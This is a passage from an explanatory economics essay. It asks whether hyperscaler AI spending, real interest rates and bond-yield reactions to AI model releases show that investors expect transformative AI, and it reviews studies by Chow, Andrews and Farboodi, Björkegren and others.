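A more useful survey would ask executives how much of next year's planned spending they would cancel if they learned that AI would never become much more capable. Their answers would separate spending on existing uses from spending that depends on further progress. It could also ask how much they would cancel if AI kept improving but did not transform the economy within ten years. Spending they would cancel in this second case is closer to anticipatory investment, while spending they would cancel only in the first depends on ordinary technical progress.

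### Reasons to shade the truth

Talk of superintelligence can help a company recruit, since few researchers would change employers to work on improving advertisements. In July 2025, when Meta was trying to hire researchers from its rivals, Zuckerberg described his hopes for superintelligence and told investors he was building an "elite, talent-dense team".

Talk of demand is more useful for calming shareholders who worry about costs. Meta's shares rose by as much as 11% in after-hours trading after the July 2025 results, but fell sharply in October after the company announced higher spending, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). The shares rose more than 5% after hours in October 2026, when Zuckerberg said the investments were paying off. Meta mentioned superintelligence on both 2025 calls, so the word probably mattered less than profits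 and spending. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Meta also recorded a large one-off tax charge in October 2025.

Some executives can speak more frankly than others because shareholders who dislike talk of superintelligence can't easily remove them. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. These founders still need investors' money, but they have a protection against removal that Jassy lacks.

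Incentives can make a statement weaker evidence even if the speaker is sincere. Suppose we start again from a 30% chance of anticipation and a 70% chance of ordinary growth, and use invented numbers for what executives say. If an executive would talk about preparing for superintelligence with probability 0.3 under anticipation and 0.05 under ordinary growth, hearing such talk raises the 30% to 72%. But if the talk also helps with recruitment, the probability under ordinary growth might be 0.15, and hearing it raises the 30% only to 46%. A stated reason is therefore more believable when the speaker has something to lose by giving it.

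Zuckerberg's argument for building early was fairly good evidence of Meta's motives in October 2025 because investors were already nervous about spending. Amazon's talk of demand is weaker evidence of its motives because shareholders want to hear it. Signed orders make the demand easy to believe, but Amazon could also expect transformative AI.

### Sorting the reasons

Researchers could record the reasons companies give for capital expenditure, rather than score sentiment as the Fed study does. They would read every passage that explains this spending, whether or not it contains the word "AI", and assign each reason to one of four categories.

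| Category | What justifies the spending | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Existing customers, signed orders, or sales growing much as they have been | "Customers want more than we can supply" |
| Transformation | AI becoming capable enough to change the economy | "We need to be ready when AI can run a company" |
| Rivalry | Competitors' plans, or the need to lead | "We can't afford to fall behind" |
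| Unclear | AI's promise in general | "The opportunity is enormous" |

A passage can give several reasons, so coders should record each one separately and note whether it explains how much the company is building or how early.

Alphabet said it was investing "due to the demand we're experiencing from cloud customers." This reason belongs under demand, and it explains the amount invested. The rest of the sentence, about growth opportunities across the company, is unclear. The demand code describes only why Alphabet is building and doesn't cover why its customers are buying.

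Zuckerberg's plan to "aggressively front-load building capacity" for the most optimistic cases belongs under transformation, but it mainly explains the timing. His next point, that the core business could use the extra computing power, belongs under demand and explains why Meta could afford to build so much. Putting the whole passage in one category would lose that difference.

At least two people should code the passages independently, without knowing the company or the date. A coder who knows that Zuckerberg is speaking may expect to hear about superintelligence and read it into a vague sentence. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 85 of 100 passages and would have agreed on 40 by chance, they have reached 45 of the 60 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 0.75. A much lower figure would mean that the categories or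 the executives' statements were too vague.

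## What expectations of transformative AI should do to interest rates and share prices

Economists also look for signs of transformative AI in markets that have nothing to do with AI companies. Someone who expects those companies to make good profits might buy their shares, but has little reason to change how much they save for retirement. Someone who expects the whole economy to grow several times faster, or who fears that AI will kill everyone, does have a reason. If enough savers held either belief, interest rates on all safe loans would change, including loans to governments.

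In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use real interest rates to forecast transformative AI. They define AI as transformative if it raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction, and argue that expecting either outcome would sharply raise real interest rates.

### Why expected growth raises interest rates

Suppose a household is deciding whether to spend $100 now or lend it for a year. Next year's spending is worth less to the household because people are impatient, might not live to enjoy it and may be richer by then. The interest has to make up for all of this:

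real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly extinction risk + (growth ÷ willingness to shift consumption over time)

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. The willingness in the last term measures how readily people accept uneven spending over time in return for interest. If it is 1, each 1% rise in a household's spending reduces the value of an extra dollar to that household by about 1%. If it is 0.5, the reduction is about 2%.

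If willingness is 1 and growth is 10%, an extra dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 as much as a dollar today, so a lender needs about $1.10 back to be equally well off. Impatience of 1% a year raises that to $1.11, a real interest rate of 11%. The table below also assumes 1% impatience, with no extinction risk.

| Willingness to shift consumption | Real rate at 2% growth | Real rate at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
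| 0.5 | 5% | 21% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |

Expecting 10% growth instead of 2% raises the interest rate by 4 to 16 percentage points. A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add about one more point to each figure.

### Does growth raise rates in practice?

Payments on inflation-linked government bonds rise with prices, so their yields are real interest rates. To test the link, Chow and colleagues compared these yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with each country's economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth.

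This comparison contains less information than the number of points on the charts suggests. The American data run from 1999 to 2022, so the 20-year periods overlap almost entirely and amount to roughly one independent observation. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and call the correlations suggestive.

They therefore ran other tests. One compared changes in forecasters' long-term growth expectations with changes in real rates. Another used surprises in the value of new patents, which should change expected growth for reasons that have little to do with interest rates. They also calculated real rates for 89 countries by subtracting professional forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. All of these tests supported the same conclusion.

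Earlier researchers had often found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues focus on long-term rates because over short periods rates affect growth, as when a central bank slows the economy by setting rates too high. But their evidence comes from ordinary changes in growth, and nobody has observed how savers behave when they expect growth of 10% or 30%.

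According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper still finds that real rates rise with expected growth. It also discusses how uncertainty can push rates down, and an appendix covers cases where faster growth need not raise them, such as when people don't plan far ahead or when they judge their living standards against a benchmark that rises as everyone gets richer.

### What low rates could rule out

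In their 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. The thirty-year American rate was then about 1.5%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly underestimating it. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices already reflect what investors know.)

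But low rates are much better evidence against investors being nearly certain of a boom than against their seeing a modest chance of one. Suppose growth will be 2% for five years and may then jump permanently to 10%. Under the middle row's assumptions, investors would pay $41 today for $100 in thirty years if they were sure there would be no boom, and $6 if they were sure there would be one. If they were unsure, they would pay an average of the two prices, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

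| Chance of the boom | Price of $100 due in 30 years | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $38 | 3.3% |
| 20% | $34 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $24 | 4.9% |
| 100% | $6 | 9.6% |

The yield rises slowly at first because most of the bond's value comes from the possibility that there is no boom. Even a 20% chance of extinction, which would make the payment worthless, would raise the yield only to 3.8%.

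Beliefs about transformative AI that are strong enough to justify a great deal of anticipatory investment could easily be too weak to detect in bond yields. In the invented example of the chip buyer, a company can break even on a data centre while giving transformative AI only a 10% chance. If every bond investor held the same belief, thirty-year yields would be just 0.3 percentage points higher.

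### Real rates in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since the essay appeared. The thirty-year US yield was 2.58% in December 2025 (ALFRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and 2.72% on June 11, 2026 (Multpl, *30 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). In July the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at a yield of 2.438%, the highest at such an auction since 2008 (东方财富网, *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高*, 2026). By early December the ten-year yield had reached 2.95% (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

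A rate of 2.95% could mean that investors expect growth of about 1%, 2% or 4% a year, depending on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. We therefore can't infer much about expected growth from the level of rates alone. The increase is more informative. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so higher expected inflation can't explain most of it.

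Real interest rates can also rise for reasons other than expectations of transformative AI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. A company that borrows to build data centres competes for savings whether it is preparing for transformative AI or serving customers who have already signed contracts. In May, Reuters columnist Mike Dolan also attributed higher yields to AI investment, along with an oil shock and expectations of faster productivity growth.

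Central banks can also move real rates quickly. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on November 6 to 2.92% on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In the same period, MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that investors were worried about Federal Reserve rate increases. The ten-day rise was about as large as the effect of a 10% chance of a boom in the example above.

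### Saving for a disaster

The Ramsey rule above leaves out uncertainty. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may save more in case things go badly, which economists call precautionary saving. Suppose a household with a willingness of 1 and impatience of 1% thinks its spending next year is equally likely to rise by 50% or fall by 30%. The average is 10% growth, which would imply a real rate of 11% if it were certain. But because a dollar is worth much more to the household in the bad case, it would lend at a real rate of minus 3.6%.

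The effect of extinction risk on interest rates is also disputed. Someone who borrows to spend before an expected catastrophe will be in trouble if it doesn't come, so it may be wiser to plan for surviving. But rates would rise even if people took on no debt and only put a little less into their pensions. Chow and colleagues cite research that links people's saving to their risk of dying.

People may not distinguish extinction from lesser disasters. Someone who fears a war or years of unemployment caused by AI has good reason to save more. A general increase in fear of AI could therefore push interest rates up or down.

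Future products are another reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* quotes Nicholas Decker's objection that growth brings better things to buy as well as more of the same. If AI might produce a treatment for ageing in 2040, even people who expected to be richer by then would want money to pay for it. This weakens the assumption that an extra dollar matters less in a richer future.

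### Why traders might not correct the market

If markets are underestimating transformative AI, people who know better should be able to profit. Chow and colleagues discuss ways to bet on higher real rates. One way is to short long-term bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later, at a lower price if rates have risen.

In early 2023, an inflation-linked promise of $100 in thirty years cost $64, a yield of 1.5%. By June 2026, the yield had risen to 2.7% and the same promise was worth about $49 after inflation. A trader who had shorted it would have profited without waiting for transformative AI, even if they were wrong about why rates would rise.

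But the bet could easily have lost money first. If yields on a new thirty-year promise of this kind fell from 2.7% to 1.7% in a recession, its price would rise by about a third. A fund that had shorted it might have to close the position at a loss, even if its managers were right about AI. Also, if prices adjust only when the boom arrives, the trader gets the money when everyone is rich and an extra dollar matters least, and if the outcome is extinction, nobody is left to collect it.

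A few well-informed people at AI companies may therefore have little influence on prices in the $32 trillion market for American government debt. They could also buy AI shares, which are a more natural bet for someone optimistic about their own company. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

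### When the gains go to other people

Even economists and investors who take an AI boom seriously disagree about whether it would raise or lower interest rates. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that real rates would rise for a considerable time. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond investors, argues that AI could lower them.

The effect on interest rates depends heavily on who gets richer, because the growth in the Ramsey rule is growth in the spending of people who buy bonds, which may differ greatly from growth in the whole economy. Suppose bond buyers do 40% of all spending and the owners of AI companies and other risky assets do the rest. If the owners' spending grows by 19% and the bond buyers' falls by 1%, total spending grows by 11%. But the bond buyers expect to be slightly poorer, so with impatience of 1% and a willingness of 1, they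 will lend at a real rate of zero.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, reached a similar result with a full model in 2026. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the safe interest rate in his model falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The equity premium, the extra return that shares pay over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Long-term yields fall only a little, even if companies adopt AI very quickly, so an investor watching them could miss the transformation.

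With a gap this large, the owners could profit by borrowing at nearly zero to buy more shares, which would push interest rates back up. Bond buyers could also sell their bonds and buy shares. For rates to stay low, something has to stop both groups, such as limits on borrowing or a fear of losing everything if the shares crash. The more easily people can move between bonds and shares, the stronger Chow and colleagues' argument is.

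A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had found the opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. The paper assumes that AI replaces all human labour as soon as someone invents it, and that households then receive income from AI workers according to how much capital they own. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more of the AI workers. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and households base their expectations of when this will happen on published AI forecasts.

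One-year interest rates in this model rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% when there is no contest for AI workers. Rates rise even though households save more, because capital gives a household a claim on future AI workers and bonds don't. Bonds therefore have to pay more to attract buyers. If $100 of capital earned $3 this year and its claim on AI workers was worth another $8, a $100 bond would have to pay $11. The extra saving doesn't get any household more AI workers, because the number of AI workers is fixed and all households are accumulating capital at once.

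In both of Maresca's models, AI moves income from workers to owners. Interest rates rise in the earlier model because people who fear losing their wages can compete to become owners. Rates fall in the later model because the people who buy bonds receive little of the gains.

### High rates now, low rates later

Rates could also move in both directions at different times. In Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

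R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth for its own sake. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then triples, θW becomes 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

During the boom, however, rates rise. The owners have to cut their own spending to pay for data centres, and they do this only because they expect high returns. In Caballero's model those expectations are too optimistic, so share prices eventually fall. The economy stays at the richer level if it has built enough before the crash, but returns to where it started if the crash comes too early.

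The high real rates of 2026 are consistent with the first stage of this model. They would then be evidence of an investment boom, but not evidence that investors had correctly foreseen what AI would do. The model's numbers are only illustrative, so we can't use it to predict when rates should change direction.

### Safer government debt

The Ramsey rule describes the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan, and American government debt may not be perfectly safe. Its yield also compensates investors for the risk that the government's finances will deteriorate. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth could reduce this compensation by enough to lower yields overall.

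When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it, but most government spending doesn't. For example, Medicare costs depend largely on how many people turn 65, and pensions already in payment rise with prices, not wages. Kung and colleagues use official budget estimates to calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of the government's debt. If investors fully took this into account, ordinary Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

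This result already includes the effect that Chow and colleagues describe, because Kung and colleagues assume that the safe real rate rises about as much as growth. Without that assumption, the gain would be $2.5 trillion. Both arguments can be right, because faster growth could raise the rate on a perfectly safe loan while also making government bonds safer.

They also point out that the argument would be weaker if Congress gave away the extra revenue. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 helped use up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. A transformation that replaced most workers might weaken the argument further, because much of America's tax revenue comes from wages and the estimates assume that the tax system will keep working roughly as it does now.

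Andrews and Farboodi offer some evidence against this explanation. If AI progress made American debt safer, the price of insurance against a government default should fall when developers release new models, but they found that it changed little. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Kung and colleagues expect about two fifths of the fall in yields to come from lower expected inflation, and most of the rest from a smaller premium for holding long-term debt. The price of default insurance might not reflect much of that. But lower expected inflation can't explain a fall in the yields of inflation-linked bonds.

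### Why high share prices are ambiguous

AI companies should gain most from transformative AI, but Chow and colleagues argue that share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. The risk of extinction lowers share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today.

The effect of faster expected growth on share prices depends on how willing people are to shift consumption over time, which economists measure as the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Take a share whose dividends grow as fast as the economy, and suppose there is no risk and people discount future wellbeing by 3% a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% cuts the price from $20 to about $8 for each dollar of yearly dividends. If it is 1.25, the price rises from $38 to $100, and if it is exactly 1, the price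 stays at $33. A rising stock market therefore doesn't show whether investors expect faster growth unless we already know this elasticity.

Individual AI companies can also become more valuable by taking business from other companies, without any change in the economy's growth. Some people might buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that could lose much of their livelihood in a sudden AI breakthrough. AI shares would rise in value when these households needed money, so they work as partial insurance. The households can't buy stakes in all the companies that would benefit, because founders and early investors hold many of those stakes and some of the companies don't exist yet. The households therefore pay extra for the AI shares they can buy.

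In Chen's main example, a breakthrough raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household has 25% less to spend. Dividends from AI shares rise 3.2-fold. The household is so risk-averse that an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. So each dollar that AI shares pay in dividends today becomes a payment worth about ten of today's dollars to the household, compared with about four for other shares.

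With a 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year, AI shares cost roughly twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, since the insurance AI shares provide is useless to people who don't survive. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen notes in the preface that a later part about blocking AI development contains an error, but the error doesn't affect this argument.

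Chen's explanation makes it harder to use share prices to estimate the chance of a boom. Wachter and Wachter's figure of 4% a year assumes that shareholders accept low dividends because they expect them to grow. If shareholders are also paying for insurance, a smaller chance of a boom could explain the same prices.

It is unclear how many people buy AI shares for this reason. Someone with an ordinary job and few savings can't buy much insurance, however worried they are. If the motive were important, people in jobs that AI could soon do should hold more AI shares than equally wealthy people in safer jobs. The premium should also shrink as more AI companies sell shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026, because households could then insure themselves more fully.

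## How bond markets reacted to new AI models

Researchers can infer little about expected growth from the level of interest rates, so they study changes instead. In an event study, they pick many dates on which news about one subject arrived, measure how far a price moved around each date, and average the results. On any single date, unrelated news such as a jobs report or a war may move the price more than the news being studied. But unrelated news should push the price up about as often as down, so most of its effect cancels out in the average.

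For example, if unrelated news typically moves a bond yield by 0.3 percentage points in either direction over a few weeks, averaging over 30 independent dates would reduce that typical movement to 0.3/√30, or about 0.05 points. A real effect of 0.1 points would then be noticeable in the average, though not on any single date.

Andrews and Farboodi used this method to see how American government bonds, whose payments don't depend on AI companies' profits, reacted to releases of new AI models. Nvidia's shares and the wider stock market moved only slightly more around the releases than around random dates.

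Bond yields fell around the releases, so prices rose. An MIT Sloan article on the research mistakenly reports that prices fell.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 31 models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day, so there are 30 release dates. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four developers because their models were most often near the top of Arena, a public ranking based on which of two answers people prefer.

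At some maturities, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points from their level 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each model release. They were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell.

Averaging the change in yields around each release can mislead when releases are close together. August 6, 2025 was the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, so a fall in yields that day would count towards both. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimate a separate effect for each day before and after a release, and treat the change in yields on any date as the sum of the effects that apply to it. Adding up the daily effects gives the total change around a typical release. The method assumes that every release has the same effect and that the effects of neighbouring releases add together.

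They then sort the releases into good and bad news about AI progress using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One Metaculus question asks when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test (a test of whether people can tell it from a human), show general robotic abilities and do well on several tests of knowledge. They count a release as good news if the median forecast date was earlier 15 trading days after the release than 15 trading days before it. Seventeen release dates counted as good news and 13 as bad.

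### Could the falls be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi's main check is a permutation test. It replaces the release dates with random ones, keeping the same number in each year, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If 100 of the random sets, or 2%, showed a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be 0.04, because the test doubles that percentage to also allow for unusually large rises.

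This assumes that developers scatter their releases at random within each year, but one company's release may prompt a rival to release sooner. A second check, the time-shift test, keeps the real release dates and slides the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields fall just as much around the release dates after the shift, the releases probably didn't cause the original fall. The test needs many months of data after the last release, so it leaves out the eight dates after July 7, 2025.

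The p-values below are corrected for testing many maturities and two kinds of bond. Lower values mean chance is a less likely explanation, and researchers often use 0.05 as the cutoff.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days either side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
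| Bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each test has two chances to find an effect, one for each window. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller of the two p-values to get a single result. For all releases, this gives 0.078 in the permutation test and 0.16 in the time-shift test, neither below 0.05. For the good-news releases, it gives 0.014 and 0.06 respectively. The case for a real effect therefore depends heavily on the Metaculus classification.

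They also compare the size of each forecast change with the size of the yield change. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall more when a forecast moved further towards the present. The rank correlation was 0.59 for twenty-year bonds, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the longer window it was 0.17, which could easily be chance.

The falls in yields after good news survive most of the other checks. Leaving out any single date changes little, even the release of GPT-4, when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days earlier could have affected yields. Leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates makes the results statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news leaves the falls significant at longer maturities. So does drawing the random dates only from days with other scheduled events,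 such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions.

### From pessimism to several explanations

If everyone shares in the economy's growth, a fall in real yields means that investors expect slower growth or see less risk of extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, it could also mean that investors see less chance of a world so rich that money no longer matters. A bond's payment would be worthless both in that world and after extinction, so bond prices can't distinguish the two.

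The interest rates investors expect on safe loans more than ten years from now fell by an estimated 0.098 percentage points per AI model release, compared with other dates. If slower expected growth explains the whole drop, and people's willingness to shift consumption over time is 0.5, each release lowered expected growth by half as much, or 0.049 points a year. If extreme outcomes explain the whole drop, each release lowered the yearly probability investors assign to them by 0.098 points.

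Extreme outcomes probably don't fully explain the reaction. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a lower risk of it should raise both prices in the same proportion. Around the releases, the prices of long-term ordinary bonds rose more than those of inflation-linked bonds, so investors may also have expected lower inflation.

The authors' interpretation has become much more cautious since the first version, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*.

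| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates used | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Period | 2023–24 | 2023–24 | November 2022 to December 2025 |
| Main measure | Mean | Median | Regression |
| Fall in yields, percentage points | Over 0.12 | Over 0.10 for most bonds | Over 0.10 for some bonds |
| Implied cut in yearly growth per release, percentage points | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.049 |

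In their July 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi concluded that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. In September, they still emphasised lower growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, but gave more space to other explanations. They also corrected an earlier calculation that had used the wrong sample. By July 2026, they considered the falls in yields compatible with faster growth, for example if AI's gains go mostly to people who don't buy bonds or if growth makes government debt safer.

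The two versions also use Metaculus differently. In the September version, forecast dates for a weaker form of general AI moved earlier around the typical release, while those for the more demanding question showed no clear change. The 2026 version uses the demanding question but looks at each release separately.

Some of the dates also changed between versions. Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 11, 2024 to January 30, 2025, and xAI's Grok 1.5 from March 28 to May 15, 2024. OpenAI's o1 is now dated to its September preview instead of its full release in December. There are reasonable arguments for either set of dates, and yields fell on average with both, which is reassuring. But there is a lot of freedom in choosing dates, so the exact size of the fall deserves little weight.

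### Open-weight models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around the release of open-weight models. The sample contains 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open models come mainly from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, with some from Google and OpenAI. Björkegren estimates the effects of both kinds together to avoid attributing a movement around an open release to a closed release a few days earlier. The table shows the estimated change from just before the window to 15 trading days after a release, compared with the trend.

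| Bond maturity | Open models | Closed models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.05 points | −0.10 points | 0.05 points |
| 10 years | +0.13 points | −0.20 points | 0.32 points |
| 30 years | +0.13 points | −0.18 points | 0.30 points |

The thirty-year changes, weighted by the number of models, average to a fall of about 0.03 points. Björkegren's direct estimate for all the releases together is also close to zero. Andrews and Farboodi had good reason to concentrate on leading developers, whose models reveal most about the limits of the technology. But leaving out most of the open models gives a misleading total for how AI releases as a whole have changed investors' expectations.

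The rise around open models is less certain than the fall around closed ones. Its p-values are 0.06 to 0.07 for the longer bonds, and in some checks it is hard to distinguish from the trend. The difference between open and closed models is much more reliable. Björkegren also split the models by quality, distance from the best model, country and change in the Metaculus forecast, but none of these consistently explained the reactions. Trying five splits raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, but the p-values for the ten- and thirty-year differences stay below 0.05 even when multiplied by five.

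Björkegren does not find a difference by Metaculus forecast, which is in tension with Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results, since those depend on such a difference. However, the samples differ, and Björkegren's estimates for closed models alone tend in the same direction as Andrews and Farboodi's, though they are very imprecise.

Several things could explain why yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models, even though the technology is similar. Open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may borrow to do it. Open models may also spread the gains more widely. If interest rates depend on whether bond buyers share in AI's gains, a closed model that mostly enriches its owners could lower yields while an open one raises them. Or developers may have happened to release the two kinds under different bond market conditions.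 Björkegren says the small amount of data leaves many explanations possible.

### Crowded dates and early leaks

Sixteen of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates are in 2025, and nearly every trading day that year was within three weeks of one of them. The longer window covers 61 trading days, so only about 13 windows fit in the 38-month period without overlapping. With 13 independent dates, the unrelated news in the first example would typically leave a movement of 0.08 points, which is close to the estimated effect.

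The permutation and time-shift tests allow for this overlap because their made-up comparisons overlap too, but the rank correlation does not. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so they share almost the same change in yields and the same change in forecasts, yet the rank correlation counts them as two separate matches. It is also impossible to tell which model moved the forecast.

Leaks are another difficulty, because outsiders often test a model before its release. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days early. The windows therefore start well before the release. But yields in the 2026 version start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before release, earlier than most testers are likely to have had access. The fall started about 7 days before release in the first version and 2 to 5 days before in the second. Rumours could explain an early start,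 but if leaks were the main cause, we might expect the timing to depend less on the sample and method.

It is also odd that yields fell so consistently. If investors knew that new models tend to lower yields, they would buy bonds earlier, and later releases would have less effect. Good news might still lower yields, but bad news should then raise them, and it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the "bad" releases were good news in other ways. The probability on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news releases and 1.3 points around the good-news ones. But that probability was already above 95% by the autumn of 2023, so nearly all of these increases came from the first seven dates, and the averages are weak evidence about the other 23.

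In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi expected larger movements than usual around model releases, some up and some down, but found movements of ordinary size that tended to go down. This could happen if each release brought only a little news, always in the same direction, but chance could also produce the same pattern.

### Adding up the effects

The individual falls are believable, but their total is much less so. Thirty cuts of 0.049 points would lower expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, for example from 2% to 0.5%. The extreme-outcome reading requires the yearly probability to fall by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, or about 26% over ten years. It is hard to believe that bond traders held that view when ChatGPT came out.

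The actual thirty-year real rate rose by about 1 percentage point between early 2023 and December 2025. If the releases lowered long-term real rates by nearly 3 points, something else must have raised them by about 4. That could include AI news that came at other times or was of other kinds, such as the open models. The alternative theories explain how yields could fall without pessimism about growth, but they still have to account for a total drop this large.

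Many estimates of America's natural interest rate, the real short-term rate at which the economy is in balance, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026), a separate event study, finds that AI news doesn't explain the increase. This is compatible with AI news lowering rates, as Andrews and Farboodi found, or having no overall effect, as Björkegren found.

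Models released in 2026 offer a fairer test because researchers chose these methods before seeing how bonds would react. If the earlier patterns were real, yields should fall again around the release of closed models that lead forecasters to expect general AI sooner, and rise around the release of open ones.

### What this says about data centres

If the reaction is real, bond investors expect AI to affect more than the profits of AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but the paper's definition of it includes changes smaller than an industrial revolution. A 0.1-point fall in yields could come from slightly lower expected inflation or a modest shift of income towards people who save. An event study also measures only changes in belief. Investors who raised their estimate of AI's chance of transforming the economy from 1% to 3% might move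 yields about as much as investors who raised it from 20% to 22%.

The evidence is even less informative about why companies build data centres. Government bond traders don't decide how much companies such as Microsoft spend, and their reaction barely changes the cost of building. If the return investors require on AI chips fell by 0.1 percentage points, the user cost would drop from 40% to 39.9%.

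A more direct study would look at whether the hyperscalers raised their budgets after a surprisingly capable model came out, even when their sales forecasts hadn't changed. But they usually update their spending forecasts only once a quarter, and every quarter of 2025 had at least two major releases, so it would be difficult to tell which release led to a change in spending plans.
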